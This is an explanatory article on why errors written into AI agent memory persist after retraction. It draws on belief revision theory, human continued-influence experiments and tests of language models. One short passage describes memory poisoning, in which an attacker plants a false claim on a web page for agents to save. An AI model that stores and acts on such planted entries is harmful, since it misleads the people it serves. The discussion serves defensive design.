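# Why errors written into agent memory are hard to retract

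## What is agent memory, and what does it take to retract an entry?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model reads an input, chooses an action such as a web search or a purchase, looks at the result and chooses again. Agent memory is the store of notes that the program keeps from one session to the next, such as a customer's preferred date format or what went wrong in last week's test run. Each note is an entry. A false entry is hard to retract because, by the time the correction arrives, the agent has often acted on the entry and written others based on it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for a similar problem in people, who go on using a claim in their reasoning after someone has retracted it.

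### The memory loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop. At step t the agent receives an input xₜ. A retrieval function R searches the store Mₜ for entries that bear on that input, and the language model π turns the input, the retrieved entries and the current goals gₜ into an action:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

An update function U then takes the old store, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward rₜ, and produces the next store:

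Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The model is the reader when it uses retrieved entries, and a write is any step that adds or changes an entry. Besides appending entries, a good update function summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. The two equations feed each other because what the agent has stored shapes its actions, which then determine what it can write about next. This is why Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

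*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four occasions when agents write to memory: when they are explicitly told to remember something; when a standing policy in the developer's instructions has them save whatever seems relevant; when they condense a history that has grown too long or a session that is ending (compaction); and when they turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only an explicit instruction specifies the content. In the other three cases, the model decides what to keep, and the systems the paper describes later retrieve what it saved without checking where it came from.

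A model's information can sit in its context window, its weights or a memory store. The context window is the text the model can see at one moment, and a new session starts with a fresh one. The weights are the numbers set by training. They last, but changing them takes more training, and nobody can simply delete a sentence from them. (Some writers use "memory" for all three; *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a taxonomy with a "parametric" form alongside memory held as text.) The entries in a memory store outlast the session and stay readable, so they should be the easiest of the three to correct. But the agent's beliefs, in any useful sense of the word, aren't all in the store. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a belief may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and model parameters, which makes the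 classical theory of belief change hard to apply.

### Kinds of entry, and the case of Arden

Suppose a purchasing assistant orders packaging for a small manufacturer. It reads in a digest of supplier inspections that a firm named Alder failed its safety audit. The assistant confuses Alder with Arden, one of its regular suppliers, and stores "Arden failed its safety audit". It concludes that it should avoid Arden and stores that too. At the end of the month it condenses its notes into a supplier review, which repeats the advice about Arden. It stops ordering from Arden, so it receives no new deliveries that might cast doubt on the entry. Some months later a colleague writes that Alder failed its audit and Arden passed.

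| Kind of entry | What it holds | In the Arden case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Inputs, actions and results as they occurred | The digest, and what the assistant did with it |
| Extracted fact | One claim, lifted out of its context | "Arden failed its safety audit" |
| Lesson | Advice for later tasks | "Avoid Arden" |
| Summary | Many entries in condensed form | The monthly supplier review |
| Procedure | Steps or code that the agent can run | A reordering routine that skips Arden, had the assistant saved one |

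Researchers classify memory entries in different ways. Du borrows "episodic", "semantic" and "procedural" from psychology, while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides experience into cases, strategies and skills. For retraction, the important difference is how far an entry has moved from its source. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), raw entries match the agent's execution traces one to one, whereas a refined entry becomes independent of the trace that produced it. Refining is meant to create this independence. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. Storing "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" serves the agent better than rereading three conversations, but the short entry no longer shows which conversations it came from.

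Repeated summarising makes this worse. Du describes "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details. An instruction never to call the production database directly may remain after one pass but be gone by the third. A qualification such as "according to the digest" or "not yet confirmed" seems just as easy to lose, and in the Arden case that qualification would have prompted someone to check.

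"Avoid Arden" and the monthly review are derived entries, meaning the assistant produced them from other entries. A record of the sources and entries it used would be their provenance. Some designers have started to record provenance. WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), links each stored lesson to its source evidence so that the agent can re-examine that evidence before using the lesson. Dash and colleagues find that current systems generally lack a robust mechanism of this kind.

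### Three origins of a bad entry

The Arden entry was false when the assistant wrote it, but it could have been wrong for other reasons. If Arden had failed its audit in March and passed a second one in June, the entry would have been true when written but would now be stale, meaning that it no longer holds. If a competitor had put the claim on a web page, hoping that purchasing agents would read and save it, the entry would be an example of memory poisoning, the deliberate planting of false or harmful entries. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injected instruction works only when it is in the context.

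The colleague's message might read much the same in each case, but the repairs differ. With the mix-up, nothing the assistant inferred from the audit ever had support. With the second audit, withholding orders between March and June was sensible, so the old entry should be given an end date rather than removed. If the entry was planted, its source is suspect, and everything else the assistant saved from that page needs checking too.

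### Retraction, correction and recorded reasons

A retraction withdraws a claim without replacing it, while a correction also supplies the right one. For example, if a user tells an assistant, "Disregard what I sent about Arden's audit," the retraction leaves the assistant without an answer on whether Arden passed.

Belief revision theory, a branch of logic, makes the distinction exact. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey its history. The standard version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which bears their initials, AGM, treats an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes all its own logical consequences. Expansion, K + α, adds a sentence α together with whatever follows from it, even if a contradiction results. Contraction, K − α, removes α. Revision, K ∗ α, adds α and keeps the whole consistent. The Levi identity builds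 revision out of the other two:

K ∗ α = (K − ¬α) + α

To accept the correction, the assistant must first give up the belief that Arden did not pass, and then add the belief that it did. A retraction involves only the first step, which is called contraction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) stress in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that withdrawing a claim does not assert its opposite, and that a conclusion that once relied on the claim may still be supported by other evidence. For example, "Avoid Arden" may still be good advice if Arden also delivered late three times in a row.

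After contraction, the remaining beliefs must no longer imply the retracted sentence, unless it is a logical truth, so deleting the sentence itself may not be enough. Suppose the assistant's store also contains "Every firm on the avoid list failed an audit" and "Arden is on the avoid list". If the audit entry is deleted, a reader can still infer it from these two. One of them has to be removed as well, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM makes the choice with a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent would be to give them up. A person would remove Arden from the list, knowing that it was added because of the audit. AGM doesn't represent that connection because, as Almeida and Casals note, it treats derived and underived beliefs alike once they are in the set.

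Later theorists worked with belief bases, which are finite sets of explicitly held beliefs from which other beliefs follow. An agent's store looks more like one of these. In a belief base, a conclusion that is merely derived from a belief disappears when that belief is removed. But the purchasing assistant has stored its conclusion as another explicit entry, so removing the original belief leaves the conclusion in place.

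An older line of work in artificial intelligence addressed this problem. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, described a program that stores each belief as a node together with its justifications; his fuller account of 1979 became the standard reference. A typical justification names some nodes that must be "in", meaning currently supported, and others that must be "out". A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds. A node is out when the system has no valid reason on record to believe it, even if the belief is true. A retraction should leave the node in this state.

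In such a system, "Arden failed its safety audit" might have the justification that "the digest names Arden" is in and "the digest was misread" is out. The colleague's message brings "the digest was misread" in, so the audit claim goes out. "Avoid Arden" and then the monthly review also go out, unless late deliveries or some other independent reason supports them. Support also has to be non-circular. If the assistant rereads its own review and counts the advice about Arden there as confirmation, a truth maintenance system gives that confirmation no weight, because the chain of reasons leads back to where it started.

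*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) answers philosophers' objections to recording the reasons for beliefs. Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors cited experiments in which people seldom remembered why they believed something and often kept the belief after its evidence had been discredited. They argued that a theory built on recorded reasons therefore could not describe human thinking. Doyle replied that a useful machine need not reason as people do. Gärdenfors also thought the bookkeeping took far too much work for its benefits, since people rarely withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that when justifications don't depend on the absence of other beliefs, updating takes time at worst cubic in the number of beliefs involved. He added that AGM's rankings would take at least as much work to maintain if they captured the same information.

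Doyle seems to have the better argument about overhead, and Gärdenfors's assumption that reasons rarely fall away fits poorly with an agent that saves claims from web pages and its own summaries. The harder obstacle today is that language models write free prose, while Doyle's system could withdraw only beliefs stored as explicit nodes. It did not interpret those nodes, so the program using it had to report which ones amounted to contradictions. In free prose, "Arden has had safety trouble" and "Arden failed its safety audit" are just two strings, and unless something records that one came from the other, withdrawing one leaves the other in force.

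### Delete, overwrite, mark or append

Memory systems mostly have cruder tools, the simplest of which is deletion. If the assistant deletes the audit entry, the reader won't retrieve that line again, but "Avoid Arden", the monthly review and the log of the digest all remain. Deletion also leaves no record that somebody withdrew the claim, so the next time the assistant searches its logs for supplier facts, it can misread the same digest in the same way.

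Overwriting changes "failed" to "passed" in place. This guards a little better against a repeat of the error, since a contrary entry now exists, but it erases the history. A manager who asks why orders to Arden stopped will find no record that Arden was ever marked as failed. Overwriting also assumes that the new entry is correct. Classical AGM revision makes the same assumption by always accepting new information, while Almeida and Casals describe a family of later theories that let an agent weigh the new claim's credibility first and reject it.

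A system can instead keep the entry and mark it invalid, perhaps with the date it stopped being true. This comes closest to Doyle's "out". It preserves the history, and anyone can reverse the decision. But marking works only if retrieval omits marked entries or the reader heeds the mark, because a reader that receives a marked entry still sees the false claim.

Appending a correction takes the least work but leaves both versions in the store. A search for "Arden audit" may return the old entry, the new one or both. Returning both causes contamination, where the reader has a current and an outdated version of the same fact and must work out which to use, from the dates if the entries have them. If the search returns only the old entry, the reader doesn't see the correction.

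None of these operations affects derived entries by itself. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source entries in six existing memory systems, and more than two thirds of the affected entries remained available for use. One effect of the Arden error also lies outside the store, so repairing every entry would not remove it. The assistant has months of orders with other firms and none with Arden, so a comparison of recent track records will still favour the others.

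### What deletion removes in ChatGPT and Claude

In consumer assistants, too, a claim is separate from its copies. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories apart from chat history, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it. Deleting the memory stops its use in future personalisation, but the information remains in past chats, which ChatGPT may also consult if the user allows it. To remove the information fully, the user has to delete both the memory and the chats that mention it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but does not delete the source. Turning memory off also keeps the chats, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, much as the purchasing assistant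 could misread its old digest again.

Deletion also takes time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once and the company deletes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and for data it has stripped of identifying details.

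Claude works similarly. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation, and these entries remain when the user deletes the conversation. The user can open a topic and edit or delete it, and an edit applies to all later conversations. Searching past chats is a separate feature with its own switch, so someone who corrects the topic on Arden may also need to find the old chat where the mistake first came up.

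## What is the continued influence effect in people, and how is it measured?

People show the continued influence effect even when they can report that the claim was withdrawn. Psychologists usually study it with a short news story, most often one that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988 about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Most later researchers have adapted the experiments that Johnson and Seifert (1994) based on this story in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*.

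### The warehouse fire

A participant reads roughly thirteen messages, each two to four sentences long. The first few cover the alarm and a fire captain's suspicion that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator then reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. Near the end, the investigator reports that the closet had actually been empty.

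After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the participant fills in a questionnaire. Some questions are about facts from the story, and others require inferences, such as what could have caused the toxic fumes or why the fire was so intense. A scorer who doesn't know which version the participant read counts the answers that rely on carelessly stored paint or gas. The last questions are about whether the participant noticed a correction.

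The investigator's second message corrects the claim about the closet by replacing "paint and gas" with "nothing". But it removes the best explanation for why the fire was so fierce without providing another, so on that question it is only a retraction.

The full design has three conditions. In the retracted condition, people read both police messages. In the not-retracted condition, they read about the paint and gas, but the second message says only that two injured firefighters have left hospital. In the never-told condition, the first police message already says that the closet was empty. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, point out that comparing the retracted with the not-retracted condition shows how much the retraction reduced the misinformation's influence, while comparing it with the never-told condition shows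 how much influence is left.

Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, tested all three conditions, and three other wordings of the correction, in one experiment with 116 students. Over nine inference questions, people gave an average of 0.70 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story in the never-told condition, 4.05 in the not-retracted condition and 2.16 in the retracted condition. Forgetting the correction can't explain the gap between the never-told and retracted averages, because 96% of those who received a correction recalled it.

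### Residual influence

These three averages give a measure of how much of a claim's original effect survives:

residual influence = (reliance after retraction − reliance when never told) / (reliance when not retracted − reliance when never told)

For the simple correction in the experiment by Bush and colleagues, this is (2.16 − 0.70) / (4.05 − 0.70) = 1.46 / 3.35, or about 0.44, so the correction removed a little over half of the claim's effect. A value of 0 would mean that people reasoned as if they had never encountered the claim, and a value of 1 would mean that the retraction had no effect. The value can exceed 1 if a retraction backfires, or fall below 0 if people overcorrect. The measure is unreliable when the claim had little effect to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero.

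Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, ran a similar experiment with 81 students. Some of them also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, a sign of arson. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the published averages from both papers.

| Experiment and content of the correction | Never told | After correction | Not retracted | Residual influence |
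|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: the closet was empty | 0.70 | 2.16 | 4.05 | 0.44 |
| Same experiment: no paint or gas was ever on the premises | 0.70 | 3.16 | 4.05 | 0.73 |
| Same experiment: a strike had stopped the delivery of paint and gas | 0.70 | 1.74 | 4.05 | 0.31 |
| Same experiment: the closet held coffee and soda | 0.70 | 1.85 | 4.05 | 0.34 |
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993: the closet was empty | 2.10 | 4.14 | 4.32 | 0.92 |
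| Same experiment: the closet was empty, and there were signs of arson | 2.10 | 2.60 | 4.32 | 0.23 |

Almost the same correction left 0.44 of the effect in one experiment and 0.92 in the other. Chance is a more likely reason for the difference than the baselines. Bush and colleagues had about 19 people in each condition, and a rough calculation from their published variance puts the 95% interval around 0.44 at about 0.13 to 0.74. The baselines may explain part of the difference, because the never-told group of 1993 read about the arson, which gave them another cause to mention and may have lowered their score. But even a baseline of 3.00 would reduce the 0.92 only to 0.86.

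The measured influence also depends on scoring. Some participants hedged, writing for instance that *if* there was paint in the closet, it could have caused the fumes. If only unhedged answers count, the influence remaining after the simple correction drops from 0.44 to 0.35. There is therefore no single human figure to compare a machine with, and a comparison should use the same story, questions and scoring for both.

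### How large is the effect across studies?

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, agree that corrections help and that some influence remains, but they disagree about how much. In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people. They report effects as d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Presenting the misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08, debunking it had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33, and the influence that persisted after debunking was 0.75 to 1.06.

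Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a far smaller remaining influence, a barely statistically significant correlation of −0.05 (p = .045), equivalent to a d of about 0.1. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in which studies each team included and what they counted as an outcome. How well corrections work also depends on the type of claim. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a correlation of 0.48 between correction and belief for misinformation that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation.

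The figures in *Debunking* can't be used to compute residual influence, because two ways of calculating it disagree. Dividing the persisting effect by the original effect gives 0.24 to 0.44, while subtracting the debunking effect from the original effect and dividing by the original effect gives 0.45 to 0.63. The results would match if all the comparisons shared one scale, which they evidently don't. Residual influence has to be calculated from three conditions in the same experiment.

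Replications of the warehouse story have had mixed results. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, gave a French translation to 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers instead of writing their own. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 points out of 60 to the paint-and-gas answers, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the claim. (Spreading the points evenly would have given 15.) The effect size was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 of the original experiment.

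Laurent and colleagues also discuss an earlier online replication by Connor Desai and Reimers that found no difference between the groups. Its control group read the correction but not the claim, and the correction said that the closet had "reportedly" contained paint and gas. Connor Desai and Reimers thought that naming the materials might be enough to make people mention them in their answers. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction might have worked. The design can't separate these explanations, because the control group had also read about the paint.

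### Three explanations

One explanation is that people retrieve the claim without its retraction. Both stay in memory, but a question about toxic fumes brings paint and gas to mind automatically, whereas recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. The high recall rates are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because someone who reports the correction when asked about it may not think of it when asked about fumes.

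On another account, people build a connected mental model of the event as they read, then fail to update it. Removing the paint and gas would leave a gap in the model, and they may prefer a complete but false model to an incomplete one. In another experiment from their 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert moved the paint and gas to a shop across the street, where they could not have fed the fire. When asked directly, 80% of these readers remembered what the shop sold, yet they made only 1.13 paint-and-gas inferences on average, against 3.40 among those who had read that the closet held the materials and then that it was empty. Remembering the materials was not enough to produce the inferences, because the materials also had to help explain the event.

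People apparently draw new conclusions from a claim even after they know it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested whether the effect comes instead from conclusions drawn before the correction, which would be the human counterpart of derived entries. One group read the correction immediately after the claim, with hardly any time to build on it, and another read it several messages later. The immediate group made 4.0 inferences that fitted the claim and the delayed group made 3.5, which was not a significant difference, while a group never told the claim made 1.3. If a reader in a memory system behaved the same way, deleting every derived entry would not be enough as long as the reader could still see the old claim.

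Studies testing whether the effect comes from retrieval or updating have had conflicting results. One brain imaging study found unusual activity while people read a retraction, which pointed to updating, but a follow-up pointed to retrieval. In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022) had some participants change rooms between the claim and the retraction. People tend to store what happens in different places as separate events, so if updating were the problem, the move should have made the retraction harder to integrate with the claim and strengthened the effect. It made no difference. In a second experiment, a virtual change of place weakened the effect, perhaps because it made the retraction stand out in memory. That result fits the retrieval account better.

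*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for updating. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down, supposedly because a company had dumped chemicals. Either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger made the claim, and either could deliver the retraction. Participants answered questions about their understanding of the event after the claim and again after the retraction. Half learned who was speaking before each statement and half only afterwards.

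When people knew the source in advance, a more credible informant strengthened the effect and a more credible retractor weakened it. How people understood the event after the retraction statistically explained all of the influence of the informant's credibility and part of the influence of the retractor's. When people learned the source only after reading the statement, its credibility made no difference, even though they learned it well before giving their final judgments. If the effect arose only at retrieval, credibility should still have mattered.

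The timing result is stronger evidence than the statistical mediation. The final judgments and the questions about the event both measured how much people relied on the claim, so some link between them was almost guaranteed. Hey and colleagues also found effects that updating alone could not explain, and they note that the two accounts are compatible.

The remaining explanation is that people don't believe the retraction. A reader of the warehouse story has two messages from the same investigator and no strong reason to trust the second more than the first. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the closet held paint, it is sensible for her to mention paint. Recall tests can't rule this out because people can remember a correction without accepting it.

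Several findings suggest that doubt plays a part. Hey and colleagues found that the credibility of the retractor matters, and Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim. Some participants in the study by Bush and colleagues reconciled the two messages by inventing a story, such as someone putting the gas back in the closet before the fire. The emphatic denial, that no paint or gas had ever been on the premises, left more influence than the plain one (3.16 answers against 2.16), though the difference was only marginal (p = .10). Bush and colleagues suggest that listeners expect speakers to have a reason for what they say, so a more emphatic denial can arouse doubt.

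If so, explaining how the mistake arose should help. It seemed to in their data, but their test compared the two corrections that gave an explanation with the average of the plain and emphatic denials, and the emphatic denial raised that average. Compared with the plain denial alone, the explanations reduced the number of answers that relied on the false claim by only 0.3 to 0.4 per person. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told 365 people the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Attributing the false claim to an honest error or to a lie worked no better than just saying it was false.

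Doubt and incomplete updating can both be true explanations, since a person may not revise their understanding of events because the retraction seems weak. If an agent's error comes from retrieval, the designer should make sure the agent retrieves the correction along with the claim, but if it comes from doubt, the correction needs better evidence.

### What reduces the effect?

Giving people another explanation is the best-supported remedy. In the 1993 experiment, evidence of arson cut the inferences from 4.14 to 2.60. But people still mentioned the paint and gas directly, averaging 3.25 mentions with the arson evidence and 3.71 without it, compared with 0.29 in the never-told group. The inference questions are the better guide because the count of direct mentions included written summaries of the story, where people may have mentioned the paint only as part of retelling it.

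Even this remedy doesn't always show a clear advantage over a plain correction. When Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the comparison online in 2018 with 78 people, a plain correction considerably reduced references to the paint and gas, and adding the arson evidence didn't clearly reduce them further. The wider literature is more favourable. Walter and Murphy found the strongest results for corrections that appealed to coherence (r = .55). *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) repeats advice that a replacement should explain as much as the original claim and be about as complex.

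Reminding people of the original claim when correcting it also seems to help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that reminders generally go with a smaller effect, probably because people notice the conflict when they see both versions together. It finds little support for the earlier worry that repeating a falsehood to deny it makes it more familiar and so more believable. In the paper's own eye-tracking study of 74 students, people read faster when the correction restated the original claim. By analogy, "Arden passed its audit; an earlier note said it failed, but that was Alder" might work better for an agent than "Arden passed its audit".

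Warning people in advance is less effective. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave people a detailed warning about the continued influence effect before they read the story, which reduced their reliance on the outdated claim but did not eliminate it. Walter and Murphy likewise found that rebuttals (r = .38) had more effect than advance warnings (r = .16).

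Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. According to *Debunking*, a claim's influence also persists more strongly when people have come up with their own reasons for believing it. The purchasing assistant's mistake about Arden had nearly all of these features. The claim seemed to come from an inspection digest, the monthly review repeated the advice that followed from it, and months went by before anyone objected. These factors may or may not affect a language model in the same way, but a test that corrects a fresh claim after one mention would not test any of them.

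### Where the effect is weak or absent

False claims about a person's behaviour are often easier to retract than false claims about the cause of an event. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked people to form an impression of a man named John from 27 statements, most of them bland. One was damning, such as a claim that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read that it was untrue. These participants fully discounted the claim in two of three experiments, but in the other it still affected their impression of him.

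One possible reason is that an isolated misdeed explains nothing else in the list, so removing it leaves no gap. To test this, Mickelberg and colleagues added a statement that fitted the accusation, such as a visit by John and his wife to a marriage therapist, but the results were mixed. Prior beliefs may matter more. In earlier work they describe, a false allegation about a politician's donations kept hurting the candidate only among supporters of the other party, and a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting judgments after it was withdrawn. Both claims may have matched what people were already inclined to think.

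An agent's memory entries also vary in how much they explain. "Arden's office is in Leeds" explains nothing, so an assistant probably wouldn't keep relying on it after a correction. But "Arden failed its safety audit" could explain a late shipment, a missing certificate and a colleague's complaint. Researchers who test only isolated facts, such as addresses and preferences, may therefore find a weaker effect than they would if they tested causes and lessons.

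### What would a matching test on an agent need?

Researchers first need all three conditions, with the same language model, memory system and tasks in each. For the purchasing assistant, one copy would store the claim that Arden failed its audit and later receive the correction. Another would store the claim and later receive an unrelated message. A third would never encounter the claim, even inside a correction, since seeing it there would repeat the flaw in the disputed replication. Everything else about Arden, such as its prices and delivery record, should be identical, and the researchers should run each copy many times because a model's answers vary.

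Researchers would also need proof that the agent stored the correction. Psychologists can only ask participants what they remember. With an agent, researchers can read the store and log what the search returned for each question, so they can tell whether the agent never wrote the correction, wrote it but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and ignored it. Only the last case closely resembles a person who recalls the correction and still answers "burning paint". Researchers could also check whether the model accepts the correction, which should come from a source the model has good reason to trust. Otherwise, the agent may keep using the claim out of sensible caution.

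Finally, the questions must depend on the claim without mentioning it. "Did Arden pass its audit?" tests whether the agent can look up the latest entry, while "Which three firms should we invite to bid for the packaging contract?" tests whether the old claim still affects its recommendations. Direct questions should come last, since they could prompt the agent to fetch the correction. Suppose the assistant leaves Arden off the list in 10% of runs when it never saw the claim, in 80% when nobody corrected the claim, and in 38% after the correction. The claim's residual influence is (38 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 0.40, even if the assistant answers the direct question correctly every time.

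## Do language models go on using a claim withdrawn in their context?

Language models sometimes go on using a withdrawn claim, but they also make the opposite mistake and abandon conclusions that other evidence still supports. Both errors occur when the claim, the model's first answer and the retraction are all in one context window. The model processes the whole conversation at each turn, so it receives "Disregard what I sent about Arden's audit" together with the original audit claim and has to apply one to the other. Since no search can miss the correction, these tests measure only how the model uses it.

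### Dropping an answer that is still right

In November 2026, Park and colleagues tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Each model answered a question, read a message that withdrew part of the evidence, and answered the question again with the full conversation in its context.

In the simplest of the four tasks, the model chooses among three candidates. The rule is to pick whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the correct choice because it has the highest score. If A had been given priority instead, the model would have picked A at first and should switch to B after the withdrawal.

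The models answered the first question correctly essentially every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Some of their written reasoning shows that when a candidate lost priority, they compared only the other two, as if the withdrawal had disqualified that candidate. This mistake also inflates the 93.1%. In cases where the answer should change, the highest scorer is always one of the other two, so a model that wrongly excludes the first choice still gives the right answer.

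The other tasks use existing test sets. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems with the answers "True", "False" and "Unknown". The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Direct" means the model gave only its answer, and "reasoned" means it wrote a brief reason first.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoned |
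|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and score | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The FOLIO scores need to be read carefully because the correct answer only ever changes to "Unknown". A model that replied "Unknown" after every withdrawal would be right in all the cases where the answer should change and wrong in all the others. In the changing cases, a model that wrongly answered "Unknown" before the withdrawal would also be right afterwards if it kept the same answer. That may be why accuracy on these cases was higher after the withdrawal (81.3%) than before it (63.1%).

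People who show the continued influence effect give a withdrawn claim too much weight. A model that drops B while it is still justified makes the opposite error, treating the loss of one reason for B as a reason against it. If the purchasing assistant made this error, it would resume ordering from Arden as soon as somebody withdrew the audit claim, even with three late deliveries on record.

Continued influence can be detected only in cases where the answer should change, and there was very little of it in those cases on the priority task. At most 6.9% of the answers stayed with the candidate who lost priority. Assuming that a model never told about the priority would choose by score, the residual influence is at most about 0.07.

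The residual influence could be much larger on bAbI. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, and a message withdraws the report about the garden, the answer should revert to the kitchen. Only 56.4% of direct answers were right after the withdrawal, so up to 43.6% could have repeated the withdrawn location. Since 76.1% were right before it, the residual influence could be as high as 0.57 (43.6/76.1). The true figure is probably lower, because some wrong answers may have named another place or none. With brief reasoning, the error rate fell to 19.9%.

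Accuracy also varied widely around these averages from model to model. On the priority task, in cases where the answer should stay the same, Llama-3.1-8B was right 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 29.2%, so size did not help within that family.

### Can prompts or training fix it?

Models that wrote out a brief reason did better on every task when the answer should stay the same, but they still got a quarter of the priority cases wrong. Instructions helped less. Park and colleagues told five of the models, for example, to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if it was still supported. Such instructions raised accuracy when the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the priority task and fell slightly on FOLIO. General advice to answer carefully raised accuracy by 1.4 points,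 so part of the small benefit may come from any extra prompting. The comparison with runs without instructions is also loose, because those runs started from separately generated first answers.

Park and colleagues tested whether a model's previous answer keeps it from revising. They intervened on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, by blocking the last position in the input from attending to that answer. If the answer were preventing revision, blocking it should have made revision easier. On bAbI, though, it lowered accuracy by 16.4 points in the cases where the answer should change. On the priority task, in the cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the previous answer raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3. The two logic tasks showed no consistent pattern. These results are weak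 evidence either way, because other positions in the input already contained information from the blocked text and the model could still attend to them.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked far better. After training on a task, five models improved by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points on the cases where the answer should stay the same, and Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. But training on the priority task raised the corresponding scores on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points. The models may have learned patterns specific to each task more than a general habit of checking which reasons remain.

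### Earlier values that disrupt the latest one

A conversation can also update a fact many times without anyone calling the earlier versions wrong. A patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Proactive interference occurs when the earlier readings disrupt recall of the latest. These older values are more like stale entries than false ones, but as with false ones, the model has to leave them out of its answer while they are still in its context.

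Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with the updates to the others, and the model had to report the last value for each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. When the number of updates was low or moderate, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category.

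The longer input was not the main cause. With the length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it had to report all 46. Accuracy fell less in larger models, but not in models with longer context windows. In three of four comparisons, models built to reason at length before answering did no better than their ordinary counterparts. Wang and Sun contrast these results with psychology experiments in which further updates eventually do little extra harm to people's recall. They attribute the difference to people's ability to detach an old value from its cue before taking in the new one.

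In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, models recalled the first value 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. All 39 models scored better on the first value across the range of category sizes.

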